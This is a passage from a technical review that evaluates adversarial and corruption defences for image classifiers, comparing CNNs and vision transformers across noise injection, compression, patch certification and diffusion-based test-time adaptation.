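| Square Attack | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Rotation | 63% | 31% | 30% | 28% |
| Elastic distortion | 77% | 79% | 79% | 79% |

Correlated noise is clearly a better defence against the PGD attacks than uncorrelated noise of the same strength, and the advantage extends beyond the attack used to compute the covariance. A covariance computed from images with random Gaussian noise worked about as well as one computed from an attack.

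The figures for blur and rotation are less useful than they look, because Preble and colleagues computed each covariance from the same modification, at the same strength, as the one they tested. When the covariance came from a different modification, most of the benefit disappeared. The method therefore mainly prepares a network for changes the developer has foreseen, which limits its use against distribution shift, where the problem is mostly that the changes are unforeseen.

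They repeated the attack test on a ViT-Tiny with noise after its first transformer block, using CIFAR-10 and PGD at 4/255 and 8/255. Full covariance again did best at the most favourable noise strength. But that strength was four times as high for the 8/255 attack as for the 4/255 attack, so a defender would have to guess the size of the attack to choose it. Stronger noise also lowers clean accuracy.

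Preble and colleagues call the method a proof of concept, and it did worse than adversarial training. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.1, the small convolutional network kept 74% accuracy with adversarial training and 57% with structured noise. The 57% may be too high, since they don't mention expectation over transformation (EOT).

### The attack that DIPNet still needs

Jeddi and colleagues combined learned noise at each layer with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their method kept 56% accuracy under seven steps of PGD and 53% under a stronger attack, EOT with 80 draws per step. They concluded that the method did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

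Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, retrained the same defence and attacked it for longer. Its accuracy was 56.1% after 10 steps of PGD and 20.5% after 100. They also found that learned noise makes the loss surface rough, so even a well-averaged gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. To address this, they added small random changes to the image and averaged the gradient over 16 changed copies as well as over 16 draws of the network's noise. This lowered accuracy further, to 18.2%. For Parametric Noise Injection, it lowered accuracy after 100 steps from 31.4% to 13.7%.

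A comparable test of DIPNet would run as follows:

1. Train the network, fix its weights and Σ, and keep the noise on. Choose the number of passes k that a real user would run.
2. Take at least 1,000 test images and give the attacker an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and knowledge of everything except the random draws.
3. At every PGD step, average the gradient over 16 neighbours of the image and 16 fresh draws of the noise in all layers.
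4. Run 100 steps, then 200 or more, until accuracy stops falling.
5. Save the perturbed images and classify them again with new noise.

The attacker doesn't need BPDA. A layer's noisy input is v plus noise, so its derivative with respect to v is one, and ordinary software gives the exact gradient for each noise draw. Averaging over draws is computationally heavy because it takes 25,600 gradients per image for 100 steps, so ViT-Tiny would be the sensible model to start with.

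Nobody can say in advance how many draws are enough. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) found little benefit beyond ten in its tests, while *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) used 80 and predicted that its results would weaken with many more. For DIPNet, 16 is therefore only a starting point. Another option is to avoid sampling. *May the Noise be with you* (2023) derived an approximate formula for how noise at the first layer spreads through a network, and used the formula's gradient to attack defences that add noise at prediction.

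The evaluation should also run the same attack on a network trained without noise, on one with input noise tuned to give the same loss of clean accuracy, and on an adversarially trained one. Another control comes from *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs*, in which Dapello and colleagues (2020) put a noisy model of the visual cortex in front of a convolutional network and switched the noise off only while computing the attack. Much of the robustness remained, and they concluded that training with noise had led the later layers to learn more robust features.

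For DIPNet, the evaluator could compute perturbations with the noise off and classify the perturbed inputs with it on. If these perturbations lower accuracy more than those from the full attack, the full attack is too weak. Turning the noise off in both steps would show whether the network still needs it after training. If robust accuracy stays the same, the benefit is in the trained weights, and the user can drop both the noise and the k passes.

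## Checking whether convolutional networks and vision transformers gain alike

Researchers often test a preprocessing defence on only one or two networks, so an engineer using a different architecture has to judge whether the result applies to theirs. Convolutional networks and vision transformers process the same pixels differently, and a filter may remove the patterns that cause errors in one but not those that cause errors in the other.

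### Fine and coarse patterns

ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, divides a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and represents each patch as a vector called a token. Self-attention replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, using positive weights that add up to one, and then applies a linear map. The averaging preserves any change that all tokens share and shrinks the differences between them. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) proves that the attention weights therefore always act as a low-pass filter, which weakens fine patterns (high frequencies) more than coarse ones.

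*How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (2022) reports that attention layers in a trained transformer weaken high frequencies, and argues that convolutions amplify them. In its tests, a vision transformer was vulnerable to coarse random noise, while a ResNet was vulnerable to fine random noise. If attacks follow the same pattern, blur and JPEG compression, which mainly remove fine detail, should protect convolutional networks better than transformers.

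The theorem doesn't establish this, because it covers differences between patches, not detail within them. Stripes that repeat every 2 pixels look the same in every 16-pixel patch, so they change all the tokens by the same amount. The averaging therefore preserves them, even though no pattern in the image is finer.

Pretraining also affects which frequencies a transformer uses. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training a transformer without labels. Contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar features to different views of one image, led it to use low frequencies and shapes. Masked image modelling, in which the network fills in hidden patches, led it to use high frequencies and textures. Architecture matters too. In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022), the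 plain ViT-B did better than a ResNet on the coarse content of images and worse on the fine content. Swin, a transformer that works at several scales, recognised fine content better than ViT-B.

### Conflicting evidence on attacks

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, give the most direct recent evidence of a difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers. They attacked both kinds of network, removed all but the lowest frequencies from the attacked images, and then restored the higher ones step by step. With only the lowest frequencies, convolutional networks classified attacked and clean images about equally well. As higher frequencies were added, their accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. Transformers were already 10–20 points less accurate on attacked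 images than on clean ones at low frequencies.

Two older studies also found that models differ in which frequencies they are vulnerable to. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that transformers resisted high-frequency perturbations better than convolutional networks, and that adding convolutional blocks to them reduced this advantage. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022), an attack on the phases of an image's frequency components distorted mostly high frequencies on ResNet-50 and mostly low frequencies on the other models.

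However, Chen and colleagues used small images. The finest possible stripes in a CIFAR-10 image repeat 16 times across its width, compared with 112 times in a 224-pixel photograph. High-frequency patterns on CIFAR-10 are therefore fairly coarse by the standards of a photograph.

Results on photographs are different. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, studied CLIP vision transformers with 1,000 ImageNet images. Removing middle and high frequencies sharply changed the features of attacked images but only gradually changed those of clean or randomly noisy images. An attack confined to low frequencies needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255. In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021), perturbations for a transformer were spread over almost the whole spectrum while those for ResNet-50 were concentrated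 at low frequencies, the reverse of Chen and colleagues' pattern. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), PGD at 8/255 succeeded on vision-language models about as often with low frequencies (79%) as with high ones (82%).

The choice of dataset probably explains part of the conflict. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) found that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset and differ greatly between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds that they depend on which frequencies the model has learned to use. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that an ordinary ViT-B/16 relied less on high frequencies on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

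An engineer therefore can't choose a filter by architecture alone. The effect on clean images may be easier to predict. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021), low-pass filtering reduced accuracy more in convolutional networks than in transformers.

### Compression with invented detail

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, a study from ETH Zürich, tested compression as a defence for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. Besides JPEG, they used learned codecs, in which one neural network turns the image into a short code and another rebuilds it. The codecs' training minimises

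code length + λ · distortion − β · realism.

Distortion measures how far the rebuilt image is from the original, and realism measures how closely the rebuilt images, as a group, resemble real photographs. If compression discards the texture of a tree's leaves, a codec trained only for low distortion may leave a smooth green area, while a realistic one generates plausible leaves. The codec CRDR has an adjustable parameter, β, so the same network can be tested at low and high realism.

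Räber and colleagues ran an unaware attack and five kinds of attack that took the codec into account:

- PGD with the full gradient through the codec
- BPDA with the identity as the stand-in
- BPDA with a U-Net, a network trained to imitate the codec
- an attack that tries to make the codec distort the image as much as possible
- PGD with the gradient of the same codec at another realism setting

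The table gives accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255. "Best attack" is the lowest accuracy under any of these attacks. HiFiC is related to Hyperprior but produces more realistic images.

| Codec | ResNet-50, clean | Unaware attack | Best attack | ViT-B/16, clean | Unaware attack | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 65.68% | 5.19% | 74.80% | 36.86% | 0.88% |
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 48.76% | 0.98% | 80.38% | 7.47% | 0.20% |
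| HiFiC | 61.53% | 59.52% | 11.83% | 70.76% | 62.12% | 10.06% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 58.79% | 16.43% | 68.24% | 60.44% | 14.12% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.92% | 16.30% | 52.24% | 49.24% | 14.44% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 59.80% | 34.50% | 68.82% | 62.30% | 27.28% |

For the transformer with realistic CRDR, the full gradient left 28.28%, and the gradient at another realism setting lowered this to 27.28%.

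Under the unaware attack, JPEG seems to work far better with ResNet-50, while most of the learned codecs work slightly better with the transformer. Under the best attack, ResNet-50 is ahead with every codec, by 0.8 to 7.2 points. The transformer always has higher clean accuracy, by up to 9 points.

The differences between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 may come from their training rather than their architectures. Räber and colleagues used PyTorch's improved second set of weights for ResNet-50 but the first set for ViT-B/16, and the two sets were trained with different recipes. With Hyperprior, which barely harms clean images, ResNet-50 kept 48.76% accuracy under the unaware attack and ViT-B/16 kept 7.47%. This ResNet-50 may be harder to fool with ten steps of PGD even without a codec. The study doesn't report both classifiers' accuracy under the same attack without a codec, so we can't calculate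 how much each gained.

A more even comparison comes from eleven adversarially trained models on RobustBench: five ConvNeXts, five Swin transformers and one mixture of classifiers. CRDR lowered the accuracy of all eleven, both on clean images and under attack. At 4/255, accuracy fell by an average of 5.3 points for the ConvNeXts and 5.2 for the Swins, so the architecture made almost no difference.

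### Testing the claim about realism

Räber and colleagues argue that the defence is robust because of realism, not gradient masking. Hyperprior does mask gradients. After 400 steps of PGD, ResNet-50 with Hyperprior still had 78.92% accuracy, about the same as when random numbers replaced the codec's gradient (79.22%), but using the U-Net stand-in reduced accuracy to 0.98%. Against CRDR, by contrast, the full gradient was among the strongest attacks, and with a budget of 16/255 it reduced accuracy almost to zero. The loss surface was also no rougher at high realism than at low realism.

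Realism seems to help. After a 400-step attack at 4/255, ResNet-50 kept 19.22% accuracy with realistic CRDR and 7.68% with the low-realism version. The realistic version also reduces accuracy on clean images less, but this explains only part of the gap, since 31% of its correct answers stayed correct under attack, compared with 17% for the low-realism version.

The claim that masking plays no part is harder to accept. Ten attack steps had left 36.10% accuracy on the same images, so almost half of the images that survived the short attack were still vulnerable. Both loss surfaces were about six times as rough as that of the classifier alone, which means that high realism neither adds nor removes masking.

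At 8/255, attacks on the realistic codec were stronger when they used the gradient from a much lower realism setting instead of the codec's own. Accuracy fell to 21.18% rather than 24.32% for ResNet-50, and to 13.86% rather than 17.02% for the transformer. This is a more direct sign that the codec's own gradient is partly masked, because otherwise it should work at least as well. Räber and colleagues concede that CRDR still masks gradients to some extent. A better attack may therefore lower the 19.22%, and they did not run the 400-step attack on the transformer.

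Fine-tuning ResNet-50 on low-realism images could also test why realism helps. These images contain artefacts that the classifiers never saw in training. If fine-tuning closed most of the gap, the benefit would come more from avoiding artefacts than from hiding perturbations under invented detail.

Learned codecs have a clear advantage in speed. CRDR processes 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier takes more than an hour on the same kind of graphics card.

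### Voting over narrow strips

Transformers have a clearer advantage against adversarial patches. A patch attacker may change the pixels in one small square as much as they like, as with a sticker on a road sign. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, defend against this by showing the classifier one narrow strip of the image at a time:

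1. Keep a vertical strip 19 pixels wide and blank out the rest of the image.
2. Classify what remains.
3. Repeat for all 224 starting columns, letting strips wrap around the edge.
4. Return the class with the most votes.

A patch can only influence the strips that it touches. Suppose it is 32 pixels wide, so that it covers about 2% of the image. A strip touches it if the strip starts in one of the patch's 32 columns or in one of the 18 columns to their left, which makes 50 strips. In general, a patch of width m touches at most

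Δ = m + b − 1

strips of width b. In the worst case, the attacker moves all 50 votes from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 100. A lead of more than 2Δ = 100 votes is therefore safe. If the winner has 165 votes and the runner-up 59, the attacker can get no further than 115 to 109. With 160 votes to 64, the result could become 110 to 114.

Unlike randomized smoothing, this certificate uses no random noise or estimated probabilities. It holds however much the pixels inside the patch change, but it gives no guarantee against a faint perturbation spread over the whole image, because that touches all 224 strips.

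Strips suit transformers for two reasons. Self-attention can relate distant parts of a strip in the first layer, while a convolutional network connects them gradually over many layers. A transformer can also skip the blank area. A 19-pixel-wide strip touches only two or three of the 14 columns of patches, so Salman and colleagues drop the other tokens and process 28 or 42 instead of 196. The remaining tokens keep their position information, so accuracy hardly changes. With 28 tokens, the layers that process each token separately need a seventh of the computation, and attention, which compares every pair, needs about a fiftieth.

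The table gives their results on ImageNet, with the time needed for 1,024 images.

| Classifier | Strip width | Clean | Certified, 32-pixel patch | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no defence | – | 76.1% | – | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 19 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 19 | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
| WRN-101-2 | 19 | 61.4% | 28.1% | 694.5 |
| ViT-B | 19 | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |
| ViT-B | 37 | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 |
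| ViT-B, every tenth strip | 19 | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 |

ViT-S and ResNet-50 are of similar size, but the transformer's certified accuracy is 13.3 points higher. Without a defence, its accuracy is only 3.8 points higher (79.9% against 76.1%). The configuration in the last row is the most practical because it takes about five times as long as an undefended ResNet-50 and loses little certified accuracy.

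The pretrained weights again came from different training methods. The transformers' weights came from DeiT, which uses strong data augmentation, including CutMix, a technique that pastes a piece of one image into another. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) found that CutMix alone raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under a patch attack from 19.7% to 49.1%, slightly above the 47.7% of a similar-sized transformer. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned all their networks on strips, which should reduce any advantage from pretraining but may not remove it. The time saved by dropping tokens, however, does come from the architecture.

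### Networks for small devices

Convolutional networks also differ from one another. Those for phones and cameras often use depthwise-separable convolutions, which filter each channel of the image separately and then mix the channels at each pixel. With 128 channels and 3-by-3 filters, this takes 17,536 multiplications per pixel, compared with 147,456 for a standard convolution.

In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (September 2026) tested six filters on ResNet-50 and two depthwise-separable networks, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. They took 500 images that all three networks classified correctly and attacked them with single-step FGSM, without adapting the attack to the filters. At the smallest perturbation budget, the best filter for each network corrected 52.23% of the fooled images for ResNet-50,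 25.99% for MobileNetV2 and 0.6% for EfficientNetB0. They attribute the failures to depthwise-separable convolution.

That explanation goes beyond the evidence. The two depthwise-separable networks differ by 25 points, almost as much as MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50 do. Stalder and colleagues also found that noise and bilateral filters helped an EfficientNet-B0 considerably under PGD, although they had trained the network with both.

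The attack seems to have changed the images more for some networks than for others. The study measures these changes by PSNR, where a drop of 6 dB means that the change is twice as large. At ε = 0.1, the attacked images had a PSNR of 20.19 dB for ResNet-50 and 26.28 dB for MobileNetV2, so the same stated ε seems to have produced twice as large a change for ResNet-50. This would make ResNet-50's better recovery more impressive. For EfficientNetB0, PSNR stayed at 4.56 dB at every ε, which corresponds to a typical error of 59% of the largest pixel value. Mukta and colleagues attribute this to the network's internal scaling and exclude EfficientNetB0 from their analysis of image quality, but they keep its recovery rates. If the attacked images reached the network on the wrong scale, no filter could have repaired them.

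The transfer test also gave an odd result. Perturbations computed on either MobileNetV2 or ResNet-50 fooled the other network every time, even at the smallest budget, while attacks computed directly on these networks succeeded only 90.8% and 94.2% of the time. An attack without the target's gradient should not do better than one with it, so something other than the perturbation may have caused some of the errors.

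Mukta and colleagues suggest using the filters to detect attacks instead, by rejecting an image if filtering changes the network's output a lot. But they say filtering leaves the outputs for attacked images largely unchanged, while a median filter lowered EfficientNetB0's clean accuracy by 44.8 points. If so, the rule would mostly reject clean images. Nie, Zhang and colleagues use a similar rule for CLIP, where it makes more sense because filtering changes the features of attacked images more than those of clean images.

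### A fair comparison

According to the review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), early claims that transformers are more robust came from comparing large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. Bai and colleagues made a more even comparison by training ResNet-50 (about 25 million parameters, 76.9% clean accuracy) and the transformer DeiT-S (about 22 million, 76.8%) for the same number of epochs. Without a defence, both fell to zero accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. After adversarial training, DeiT-S reached 35.50% under attack and ResNet-50 reached 26.41%. With the transformer's smoother activation function, GELU, ResNet-50 reached 35.51%. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) also found no clear winner among modern networks on shifted data.

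Each change below affects a single ResNet-50 by more than the 7.2 points that separate the two architectures with realistic CRDR.

| Change | Accuracy under attack before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GELU instead of ReLU, with adversarial training | 26.41% | 35.51% |
| CutMix in training, under a patch attack | 19.7% | 49.1% |
| 400 PGD steps instead of 10, through realistic CRDR | 36.10% | 19.22% |

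A fair test therefore has to match the networks on pretraining data, augmentation, activation function, size and clean accuracy. Size matters even within one family, since dithering harmed the largest DINOv2 much less than the smallest, and DIPNet's gains varied with model size. If the networks can't be matched, it is better to compare models only within each family, as *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) does because its transformers had extra augmentation in training.

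The attacks on the two networks also have to be comparable. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) tests its defence on two versions of CLIP, using 10 PGD steps at 1/255 for the ResNet-50 version and 100 steps at 4/255 for ViT-B/16. Because these attacks differ, the results can't show which architecture gains more. A fair comparison needs the same test images and the same perturbation budget, measured on the original pixel scale. It also needs enough steps for accuracy to level off on each network, which may take longer on one than on the other.

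Since architectures tolerate filtering differently, the evaluator should tune the filter separately for each network to the same clean cost, and then calculate

difference in gain = (robust accuracy with filter − without)ᵥᵢₜ − (robust accuracy with filter − without)꜀ₙₙ.

With 1,000 images and defended accuracies near 30%, the difference in gain between the two networks has an interval of about ±4 points, even if both score zero undefended. A larger sample narrows the interval, but comparing one pair of networks still can't separate the effect of architecture from the effects of their other differences, so the test needs several networks of each kind.

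## Testing on corrupted and unfamiliar images

Most of the attacks described so far change a pixel value by a few 255ths, but bad weather can change it far more. If fog blends a scene half and half with white, a dark pixel goes from 0.2 to 0.6, a change of 102/255. The change also varies smoothly across the image, so blurring doesn't remove it.

Diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and then removes it, has similar trouble with the fog. In the corruption tests below, DiffPure adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.23, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Averaging over a square of 16 by 16 pixels reduces this standard deviation to about 0.014, but the fog still shifts the square's brightness by about 0.35, so it remains obvious under the noise. The denoiser may also have learned to keep fog, because real photographs contain it.

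Unlike a corrupted photograph, a clean line drawing has no damage to repair. Moving it towards typical photographs means adding colours and textures that the drawing doesn't contain.

A method that fails against attackers can still help with everyday changes to images. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, a training method that attackers had already bypassed, made a network's predictions considerably steadier under small common changes, such as slight shifts in brightness or tilt.

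### ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions, at five severities each, turn ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs into 3.75 million test images.

| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the randomness of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, frosted glass, a moving camera, a camera rushing towards an object |
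| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice on a lens or window, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Poor lighting, local stretching, enlarged small images, compression |

Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply one extra corruption per group for tuning. Most papers on adaptation report plain accuracy at the highest severity level, 5, instead of the mean corruption error.

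The other two sets contain no artificially corrupted images. *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes ImageNet-R as 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, origami and toys. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 black-and-white sketches covering all 1,000 classes. Scores on the two sets aren't comparable, because a model has fewer classes to confuse on ImageNet-R.

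### Diffusion-driven adaptation

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, adapted diffusion purification to corruptions. Their method, diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA), uses the same diffusion model as DiffPure but ties the result to the original image x₀:

1. Add noise to x₀ up to a chosen level.
2. Remove a little of the noise, and estimate what the finished image x̂ will look like.
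3. Compare coarse versions of x̂ and x₀, and change the image slightly to bring them closer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise is left.
5. Classify both x₀ and the rebuilt image, average the two sets of class probabilities, and choose the highest.

Step 3 subtracts from the partly denoised image

w · ∇‖φ(x₀) − φ(x̂)‖₂,

where w sets the strength of the guidance, and φ shrinks an image by a factor D, normally 4, and enlarges it again.

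This guidance suits noisy images. At D = 4, each coarse pixel averages about 16 original pixels, which cuts independent noise to a quarter, so the guidance keeps the rebuilt image close to an outline with little noise. But φ(x₀) keeps nearly all of the fog in a foggy image, so the guidance restores any fog that the denoiser removes.

Changing the factor D involves the same trade-off. With ResNet-50 and the rebuilt image alone, going from D = 4 to D = 8 raised accuracy on glass blur from 12.0% to 19.7% and on elastic distortion from 32.3% to 41.6%, but lowered it on shot noise from 48.7% to 40.4%.

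The table gives average accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5. Swin is a transformer and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network. The table includes a small (T) and a larger (B) version of each.

| Classifier | No defence | DiffPure | DDA, rebuilt image only | DDA, both predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.7% | 16.8% | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Swin-T | 33.1% | 24.8% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 39.3% | 28.8% | 39.3% | 44.2% |
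| Swin-B | 40.5% | 28.9% | 38.6% | 44.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 45.6% | 32.7% | 42.8% | 49.4% |

DiffPure is worse than no defence for every classifier. The two larger classifiers, Swin and ConvNeXt, also do worse on DDA's rebuilt image than on the corrupted original, and their whole gain from DDA comes from averaging the predictions for the two images. The gain shrinks as the classifier improves, from 11 points for ResNet-50 to about 4 for Swin and ConvNeXt.

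DDA's benefit was even smaller when Gao and colleagues tested it on ten corruptions chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 25.8% to 29.4%, but Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T each lost up to one percentage point.

### Fog, frost and noise

In *SteeringTTA*, Yu, Oh and colleagues (2025) give an example of how DDA can fail. ResNet-50 classified a frost-covered picture of a European fire salamander as a black-and-gold garden spider, but the salamander was still among its top five predictions. DDA made the frost pattern stronger. ResNet-50 then classified the picture as a spider web, and the salamander fell out of the top 25.

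Yu and colleagues try to avoid such errors by running four denoising processes in parallel. They repeatedly favour the versions that best fit the classifier's initial list of likely classes, and later those it classifies confidently. The last column below shows results when the true label guides the selection, which is impossible in practice but indicates how much a better selection method could help. All figures are for ResNet-50 at severity 5.

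| Corruption | No defence | DiffPure | DDA | SteeringTTA | SteeringTTA with true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5.2% | 5.0% | 50.4% | 52.6% | 57.4% |
| Pixelation | 30.4% | 24.6% | 47.8% | 49.8% | 51.8% |
| Elastic distortion | 14.6% | 18.6% | 34.2% | 33.8% | 34.6% |
| Frost | 20.8% | 12.8% | 27.6% | 29.4% | 30.8% |
| Defocus blur | 12.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% | 12.2% | 12.4% |
| Fog | 21.4% | 1.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 18.2% |
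| Low contrast | 3.0% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Average of all fifteen | 18.4% | 12.9% | 31.1% | 31.6% | 33.5% |

The three kinds of noise account for about 70% of DDA's total gain over no defence. DDA gains practically nothing on fog, defocus blur and low contrast. Even using the true label doesn't help with fog, presumably because all four candidates are still foggy.

DiffPure does badly even on noisy images. It is set to remove the noise it adds, so it probably leaves much of the noise that was already in the picture. On fog, it reduces accuracy from 21.4% to 1.6%. A foggy object has little contrast, and without guidance the purifier can replace what is still visible with invented detail.

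Each figure comes from 500 images, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. SteeringTTA's average lead of half a point over DDA is therefore weak evidence of progress.

### What GDA changes

Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GDA*, replace DDA's coarse comparison with three other kinds of guidance:

- Content: each patch of the rebuilt image should have features similar to those of the same patch in the input.
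- Style: the image should match a phrase such as "photo-realistic", as judged by CLIP, a model that compares images with text.
- Marginal entropy: the classifier should give the same confident answer for 16 randomly altered copies of the image.

Marginal entropy is the entropy of the average prediction. Suppose the classifier gives one copy a 90% chance of being a dog and a 10% chance of being a cat, and gives another copy the reverse. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.33, but their average is 50:50 and has an entropy of 0.69. The guidance therefore penalises disagreement between the predictions as well as uncertainty within each one. Finally, GDA classifies either the original or the rebuilt image, whichever gives the lower entropy, instead of averaging both predictions.

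Tsai and colleagues report these results for ResNet-50 at severity 3:

| Corruption group | No defence | DiffPure | DDA, 10 steps | GDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 23.6% | 17.0% | 33.4% | 37.0% |
| Blur | 30.5% | 9.3% | 26.8% | 36.2% |
| Weather | 45.1% | 11.4% | 39.7% | 46.5% |
| Digital | 50.1% | 25.6% | 47.9% | 52.0% |

As in the other tests, denoising helps most with noise, and DiffPure does the most harm. But several of the figures may be unreliable. Another table in the same paper gives GDA 32.4% on blur, and only this lower figure fits the stated average of 41.7%. If it is correct, GDA's gain on blur is about two points instead of six.

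DiffPure's average accuracy in this table is 15.8%, lower than the 16.8% that Gao and colleagues measured at severity 5. Accuracy should be higher on the milder corruption used here, so the table probably exaggerates how much DiffPure harms ResNet-50.

DDA also ran for 10 denoising steps instead of its usual 50, which lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 42.0% to 24.2%. At severity 5, GDA's lead over DDA's published results is smaller, at 2.1 points for ResNet-50, 2.2 for Swin-T and 0.6 for ConvNeXt-T.

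For renditions and sketches, Tsai and colleagues gave DDA all 50 steps.

| Test set | Method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | No defence | 37.0% | 43.6% | 49.8% |
| ImageNet-R | DiffPure | 29.8% | 43.5% | 49.4% |
| ImageNet-R | DDA | 42.0% | 42.1% | 51.8% |
| ImageNet-R | GDA | 44.5% | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | No defence | 23.0% | 29.0% | 35.4% |
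| ImageNet-Sketch | DiffPure | 13.9% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | DDA | 23.5% | 27.1% | 34.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | GDA | 25.5% | 35.9% | 38.5% |

GDA is best in every column, but its guidance weights differed between test sets. The weight on marginal entropy was 100 for ImageNet-C and 200 for ImageNet-R. When it was set to 100 for ImageNet-R, GDA's accuracy with ResNet-50 fell from 44.5% to 38.9%, below DDA's 42.0%. A user who doesn't know what kind of images to expect can't choose the better weight, so GDA's advantage may be smaller in practice than in the table.

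### The same purifiers under attack

*Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (Chen and Lu, 2025) compared DDA and DiffPure under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. The attacks were computed without knowledge of the purifier. The last column repeats Gao and colleagues' results for corruptions. Both studies used ResNet-50, but with different trained weights.

| Purifier | Clean | Under unaware attack | ImageNet-C, severity 5 |
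|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 0% | 18.7% |
| DiffPure | 70.0% | 67.1% | 16.8% |
| DDA | 77.9% | 1.4% | 29.7% |

The ranking reverses on attacked images, where DiffPure does better than DDA. DDA keeps more of the original image, which helps with corruptions and clean photographs but can also preserve an attack. Averaging the predictions for the original and rebuilt images may make this worse. If the attacked original gives a wrong class 99% and the rebuilt image gives the right class 90%, the wrong class averages at least 49.5% and the right class at most 45.5%. DiffPure's 67.1% would probably be much lower if the attacker took the purifier into account, as it was on CIFAR-10.

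Chen and Lu also changed the colours of ImageNet photographs to match those of other pictures. This reduced accuracy about twice as much with diffusion purifiers as with MAEP, a purifier they trained to turn attacked images back into clean ones. They explain that classifiers usually train on images with altered colours, while diffusion models don't, so a diffusion purifier pulls unusual colours towards familiar ones.

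MAEP kept 73.9% accuracy under the unaware attack and 78.0% on clean images, better than DiffPure on both. These results don't yet show that MAEP is robust to a determined attacker. The accuracy of DISCO, another purifier trained on pairs of attacked and clean images, fell to zero when Lee and Kim attacked it with direct gradients.

### Adapting the weights instead

Some methods change the classifier while it is in use instead of changing the image. Tent, a method from 2020, adjusts the parameters of a network's normalisation layers to make its predictions on each batch of unlabelled images more confident. The changes accumulate from batch to batch. MEMO similarly adapts the network using altered copies of a single image, then restores the original weights.

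Gao and colleagues compared Tent with DDA on ImageNet-C at severity 5:

| Method and data | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.7% | 33.1% | 39.3% |
| DDA, any order | 29.7% | 40.0% | 44.2% |
| Tent, one corruption, shuffled, batches of 64 | 37.8% | 50.6% | 54.3% |
| Tent, mixed corruptions, shuffled, batches of 64 | 6.5% | 36.9% | 47.4% |
| Tent, one corruption, sorted by class, batches of 64 | 10.4% | 7.6% | 30.5% |
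| Tent, one corruption, shuffled, single images | 11.4% | 25.6% | 35.6% |

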